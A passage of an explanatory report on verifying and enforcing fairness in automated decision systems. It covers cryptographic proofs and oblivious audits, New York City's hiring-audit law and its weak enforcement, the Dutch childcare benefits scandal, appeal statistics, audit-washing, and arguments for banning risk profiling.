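*ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the lender's situation. It used real American mortgage applications from 2022 and proved the approval gap for 32,768 of them in 32 batches. Each batch took under 4 seconds, and the combined result was within 0.3 percentage points of the true gap. Proving a measure of calibration took about 15 seconds a batch. The demonstration covered one type of model, and the software could not yet handle boosted trees, which many credit models use. The paper also follows the supervisory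 letter SR 11-7, which regulators had replaced in April 2026.

In *FairZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) calculate a fairness score from the model's parameters and summary statistics about the population, and prove that calculation instead of individual decisions. Their method took 343 seconds for a network with 47 million parameters, whereas they cite an estimate of 115 days for OATH on a network of similar size. But the score is only a loose upper limit on the gap. One logistic regression had a real gap of 0.19 and a score of 10.32. A gap between two rates can't exceed 1 anyway, so proving a score of 10.32 doesn't by itself guarantee anything about the gap. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the score with reference scores for similar models.

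### The cost of a proof

Proving a single answer from a large model is still slow. In *zkComposer*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) measured an earlier system on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) give figures for larger models. The hardware varied, so the times are only roughly comparable.

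| One run of the model | Time to produce the proof | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 15 million parameters | 88 seconds | *Toward Web 4.0* |
| GPT-2, 64 tokens (pieces of text) | 148 seconds | Sanjaya and colleagues |
| Language model, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| Language model, 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes | *Toward Web 4.0* |

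GPT-2 produced its answer in less than a tenth of a second, and the proof took about 1,560 times as long on a machine with 192 processor cores. Sanjaya and colleagues made the proof up to 6.84 times faster by splitting it into parts that run at the same time. Checking a proof is much quicker, taking 2.4 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter model. Computing time is no longer a serious obstacle for a lender with a small logistic regression, but it still is for a company that scores applications with a language model.

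### Audits that hide the questions

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, published in August, propose an audit in which the provider can't tell which of its answers the auditor reads:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large set of cases, such as 2,000 loan applications.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them and commits to the full table of answers.
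3. The auditor selects perhaps 400 at random, including a few check cases whose answers it already knows from elsewhere.
4. It retrieves those answers without revealing its selection, calculates the gap between groups, and compares the check cases.

The retrieval uses encryption that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Suppose the table holds the answers 1, 0 and 1, and the auditor wants the second. The auditor encrypts 0, 1 and 0 and sends them to the provider, which multiplies each by the matching answer and adds up the results without decrypting anything. The total is the second answer, which only the auditor can decrypt. After the initial setup, one lookup in a table big enough for about a million yes-or-no answers took roughly a thousandth of a second.

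The provider can't limit false answers to the audited cases because it doesn't know which cases those are, so the check cases are more likely to expose the false answers. Godinot and colleagues calculated the chance of detecting providers that concealed half of their gap.

| Data and groups compared | Check cases | Ordinary audit | Hidden selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants, by race | 20 | 36.5% | 60.1% |
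| Criminal defendants, by race | 50 | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| Credit card customers, by gender | 50 | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| Social media posts, by language | 50 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The chance often roughly doubled, but it stayed tiny in the last row, where the gap was under one percentage point and the smaller group made up 8% of the cases. These results come from applying formulas to real data, not from observing providers. They correspond to an 80% chance that the provider fails to recognise a check case.

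The method also assumes that a regulator can make the provider answer the whole set, that the set represents the people the provider serves, and that the auditor has independent answers for the check cases. The last assumption matters most for confirming which system is in use, because only the check cases can connect the provider's answers to live decisions. The hidden selection protects the answers within the agreed set. For the lender, the best check cases would be applicants who have shared their letters.

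### What a valid proof leaves open

All these tools verify that an organisation followed a stated rule or met a stated test. Kroll and his co-authors state that applying a rule consistently does not make it good policy. The invented lender could prove that every refusal followed its 0.20 threshold, even though most of the applicants it refused would have repaid. The fairness tests have a similar limit, because equal approval rates don't show that the lender refused the right people in either group.

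A valid proof also does not show that the inputs were true, and neither does a matching replay. OATH assumes that applicants submit truthful information and relies on other mechanisms, such as legal penalties, to ensure it. Uddin and colleagues found a simpler problem in their mortgage data: a placeholder code had been treated as a real number, which distorted the approval gap. They corrected the error and published their data-cleaning rules. An auditor would need to check those rules before relying on the proof.

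A proof based on test data that the provider knew beforehand may not hold for live cases. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends fresh test data that is independent of the model and its training data.

### What regulators and companies use today

Most of the cryptographic systems described here are research prototypes. According to Uddin and colleagues, American bank supervisors rely on banks to send validation reports and test results, and sometimes the model and data. Examiners can then study a model closely, but these materials alone don't show that the bank used that model for its live decisions. Regulators also use evidence from affected people, as in the Dutch case against Uber, which began with a complaint on drivers' behalf.

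Companies that want to prove compliance without revealing their data mainly use secure hardware, such as Intel SGX or AWS Nitro Enclaves. The model runs in an isolated part of a computer, which signs a statement identifying the program it ran. This is almost as fast as running the model normally. But the auditor has to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have found serious weaknesses in some of these products. Uddin and colleagues consider the choice between hardware and proofs a policy decision, since proofs are slower but don't depend on a manufacturer.

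*Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI vendors it studied offered zero-knowledge proofs of their models' answers, and rated the technique as still needing research and development. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the industry's proof systems as early-stage infrastructure. A lender could adopt the simpler safeguards now. Publishing a dated hash of its model and threshold costs almost nothing, and an auditor with access to both could check every later replay against it.

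## Turning audit findings into accountability

Suppose an auditor replays the lender's refusals and finds that the board authorised a threshold of 0.30 but the software used 0.20, so the lender refused 700 applicants whom its own rule would have accepted. This finding leads to accountability only if a named person or company has to answer for the error, a forum such as a court or regulator judges the answer, and the judgment has a consequence.

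The forum also needs a standard to judge by, and here that standard is the lender's own rule, which the lender broke. If the board had authorised 0.20, the auditor could still report that the lender turned away 900 good customers, but a lender usually breaks no law by being too cautious.

| Consequence | For the 700 people refused | For later applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing the decisions | Each gets the offer of a loan | No effect |
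| Repaying losses | Each recovers, for example, extra interest paid elsewhere | No direct effect |
| Correcting the threshold | No effect | The software applies the authorised 0.30 |
| Withdrawing the system | No effect | Loan officers decide, with error rates nobody may know |
| A fine | No effect | The lender has more reason to be careful |

Only reversal and repayment help the people already harmed, and both depend on records. A lender that had deleted its scores after six months could not draw up the list of 700. Reversal would require offering loans to everyone on that list, including about 200 who would default, because all of them met the authorised rule. For some, the loan would come too late to be useful. An applicant who had borrowed $10,000 elsewhere at a rate four percentage points higher would have paid about $400 more in interest in the first year, which repayment could cover.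 Fines usually go to the state, so the Uber fine, if upheld on appeal, will not compensate any driver for lost work.

### New York City's hiring law

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to enforce compulsory bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under the city's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, and must have no job with or financial interest in the employer or vendor.

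The audit has to report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For a tool that selects candidates, this is

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group.

If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing rule of thumb, American employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination. New York's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool without breaking that law.

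A lender can also pass the four-fifths rule when its error rates differ greatly between groups. The invented lender accepts 91.3% of group A and 75.6% of group B, a ratio of 0.83, so it would pass. Yet people who would repay are three times as likely to be refused if they are in B than if they are in A.

For tools that give scores, the law replaces the selection rate with the share of a group scoring above the median of all candidates. The median may be far from the employer's own threshold. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 15 of them are men, the ratio at the employer's threshold is 5 / 15, or 0.33.

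#### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers a few months after New York City began enforcing its law on automated hiring tools. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The missing reports don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore buy the same software and only one would need an audit. An outsider who finds nothing can't tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law, a condition the study calls null compliance.

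Employers may have good reasons not to publish audit results. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, so an employer who saw a 5% chance of being caught would expect to pay about $27,000. But publishing a low impact ratio could lead to a discrimination case that costs far more.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, and 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.80. The students had found that nearly all published ratios were above that level, but both results can be true because each audit contains many ratios. If 4% of ratios were low and they varied independently, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 56% chance of including at least one low ratio.

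Many of the audits were poor evidence for or against the hiring tools. Employers may pool their data with that of other employers using the same tool, so readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. About one report in six used test data instead of data from real applicants, and some of these auditors had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so their audits did not test the tool.

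Missing data was a more widespread problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selected 45 of 100 applicants known to belong to a group, the most selected group had a rate of 50%, and another 50 applicants gave no details. If all 50 belonged to the first group, its selection rate could be anywhere from 45/150 to 95/150, depending on how many of them were selected, and its impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. The figure fell to 28% under the more plausible assumption that the applicants with missing data resembled the known ones.

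#### How the city enforced it

The city gave the job to its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). In June 2025, the department's commissioner at the time told the city council that the department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). It had also received few complaints.

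The New York State Comptroller audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The staff also made test complaints to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, so the low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying.

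The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better tracking of complaints and more use of the city's technical experts. The department refused to examine why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the potential problems the comptroller had found. Both writers work for DCI, a consultancy that sells the audits the law requires, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main findings.

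Enforcement may now become tougher. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Stricter enforcement would produce more audits, but it would still not penalize a bad result. Penalties for bad results depend on discrimination law. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Burrows, a former chair of the federal agency that enforces equal employment law, argues that the Trump administration is attacking the part of that law that covers practices with unequal effects.

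### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2005 and 2019 the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of cheating on childcare benefits. It ordered them to repay everything, often tens of thousands of euros, and many fell into severe debt.

From 2013 the authority used a risk classifier to help choose which applications staff would check. The classifier was trained on past applications, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff received the high-scoring applications without an explanation of the scores.

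The classifier was only part of the scandal. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents because they suspected the parents' childcare agency. And they read the law so strictly that a parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs could lose the entire allowance, which made false alarms very costly. If wrongly treating a family as fraudsters costs the family €30,000 and missing a false claim costs the state €10,000, the cost rule gives a threshold of 30,000 / 40,000, or 0.75. An authority that acted this severely on weaker evidence was counting the families' losses at less than their full amount.

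Fairly ordinary records and tests would have exposed these faults:

- The list of inputs would have shown an auditor that the classifier used nationality.
- Scoring the same applications twice, with only nationality changed, would have measured its effect.
- Checking a random sample of all applications would have shown whether foreign nationals really made more mistakes.
- A table setting each parent's error beside the sum demanded would have revealed the disproportionate repayments, which no test of the classifier could do.

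The scandal came out by other means. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents, contested their cases for years. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 families and called for compensation. That year Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the tax authority, wrote a memo concluding that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, then pursued the story. The Dutch data protection authority did not report until 2020 that using nationality in the classifier had been unlawful and discriminatory.

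Parents could always appeal to the courts, but this was of little use while judges accepted the rule that caused the harm. The country's highest administrative court upheld the strict reading of the law until October 2019.

The government promised each victim at least €30,000 and resigned over the affair in January 2021. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, which only moved public money from one part of the state to another. Paying the minimum compensation to 26,000 parents would cost €780 million, more than 280 times the fine. Redress has been slow, and in 2026 the Dutch cabinet still had a minister dedicated to it, Sandra Palmen.

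### How often challenges succeed

Appeals provide evidence of errors as well as a way to correct them, though few organisations publish separate figures for automated decisions. The research group KFF reported that private Medicare plans in the United States denied 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.7% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the denials appealed. The figures include decisions made by both software and people.

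Of every 1,000 denials, about 117 led to an appeal, 96 of those appeals succeeded, and 883 denials went unchallenged. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the four-fifths success rate among appeals can't be applied to all denials. But if at least one in nine of the unchallenged denials was wrong, those errors would outnumber the ones that appeals corrected.

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse claimants of fraud. The state later reviewed all the accusations and found that 85% of the 40,195 made by the computer alone were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part. The error rate was lower when staff were involved, though the cases may have differed in other ways, and 44% is still very high.

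Many people never challenge a decision because they don't know it was made. Michigan posted notices to online accounts that some former claimants had stopped checking. A job applicant in New York may never learn that software ranked them. The comptroller's staff knew the law there and still had trouble complaining, and one test caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking it. Other people don't challenge a decision because they have missed a deadline, can't afford a lawyer, or would recover too little to justify the effort.

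A successful appeal may also help only the person who brought it. In Australia, tribunal members ruled from 2017 that debts calculated by the automated Robodebt scheme had no legal basis. The government did not contest those rulings in a higher court, where a defeat would have bound it in similar cases, and kept issuing similar debts for more than two years.

At the invented lender, suppose 12% of the 1,500 refused applicants appealed. If they would repay at the same rate as the other refused applicants, 108 of the 180 would be good customers, and a perfect appeals officer would approve only those 108. The other 792 good customers would still be without loans. Raising the threshold to 0.30 would let in 500 good customers and 200 more defaulters. A regulator who sees a high rate of successful appeals should therefore ask for a review of the rule and of the cases that were never appealed.

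### Whether algorithms are easier to hold to account than people

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that software can make discrimination easier to prove. A manager who rejects a candidate may hide the real reason or not know it, and nobody can rerun the manager's decision with only the candidate's race changed. An auditor can run this test on a classifier. To secure this advantage, they argue, the law has to make organisations keep the training data, the model and a record of what they told it to predict.

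The Rotterdam case supports the view that a model can be easier to test than a person, since nobody could have run the journalists' gender test on a caseworker. The Dutch tax authority's classifier would have been just as easy to test, but for years nobody with both access to it and an interest in the answer did so. Access is also a problem in New York, where the vendor usually holds the model and the employer's auditor often gets only a table of results.

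Human decisions can also be tested. Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' bias before piloting its welfare model, and researchers have long sent employers matching CVs under different names. These methods reveal patterns across many decisions, whereas rerunning a classifier can establish how one fact affected one case. Kleinberg and his co-authors are right about single cases, provided that an outsider can demand the rerun. But people chose the strict repayment rule, and rerunning the classifier would not have made anyone answer for that choice.

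### When a weak audit makes things worse

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that a poor audit can do harm by making a bad system look approved, which it calls audit-washing. It recommends that anyone relying on an audit first find out who did it, what they examined, why, and by what standard.

Its main example shows that even a critical audit can fail. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit from outside lawyers, who published a scathing 89-page report in July 2020. The company promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all of them. The auditors were independent enough to criticise their client, but no forum could compel it to change anything.

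In New York, Gerchick and colleagues found examples of the false reassurance that the fund warns about. One audit based entirely on test data marked every result green, for "clear". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm gave a failing result.

The same law also made this criticism possible, because outsiders could not have discovered the random scores or counted the low ratios without published audits. A weak audit is most dangerous when it replaces a stronger check, for instance if a regulator declines to investigate because a certificate exists. Requiring auditors to publish their data sources and the share of missing records would reduce that danger with little extra work.

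### The case for a ban

Some critics think better audits are the wrong remedy. Amnesty International's *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026) calls on states to ban such systems in policing, migration and social security, whether they use machine learning or hand-written rules, and even when a human makes the final decision. The ban would not cover the invented lender. For profiling in other areas, Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) recommends safeguards such as transparency and effective remedies.

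Amnesty International argues that nobody can observe a person's risk of committing fraud, so developers predict something else, such as the findings of past investigations. Those records reflect how authorities have treated different groups, and Amnesty holds that no technical correction can fully remove the resulting bias. It also finds very little evidence that these systems work well enough to justify the harm they cause.

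The Dutch cases fit this argument. Rotterdam counted honest mistakes as fraud, and Amsterdam's correction did not hold in its pilot. The tax authority's classifier singled out foreign nationals, and human review protected few of the parents it flagged.

Banning a model still leaves officials to decide whom to check. If they choose by instinct, they may be just as biased and leave less of a record. Random selection avoids that bias, but it can mean investigating many more honest people. If 3% of claimants commit fraud, finding 90 of them through random checks would take 3,000 investigations, 2,910 of them of honest people. A model three times as good as chance, as Britain's Department for Work and Pensions reports its own to be, would need 1,000 investigations, 910 of them of honest people. A model only 50% better than chance, like Rotterdam's, would need 2,000, including 1,910 of honest people.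 The models' investigations of honest people would probably fall more heavily on some groups, whereas random checks would be spread evenly.

The case for a ban is therefore strongest where a system predicts barely better than chance, its labels are unreliable, and a flag can ruin someone. The Dutch benefits classifier met at least the last two conditions. The case is weaker where a flag leads only to a brief check, as when the British department's staff approve a flagged advance and the claimant typically gets the money a day later. Amnesty would answer that even a short delay is discrimination if people face it because of their group. An auditor could determine whether this happens only by measuring error rates by group on a random sample that includes people the model did not flag.
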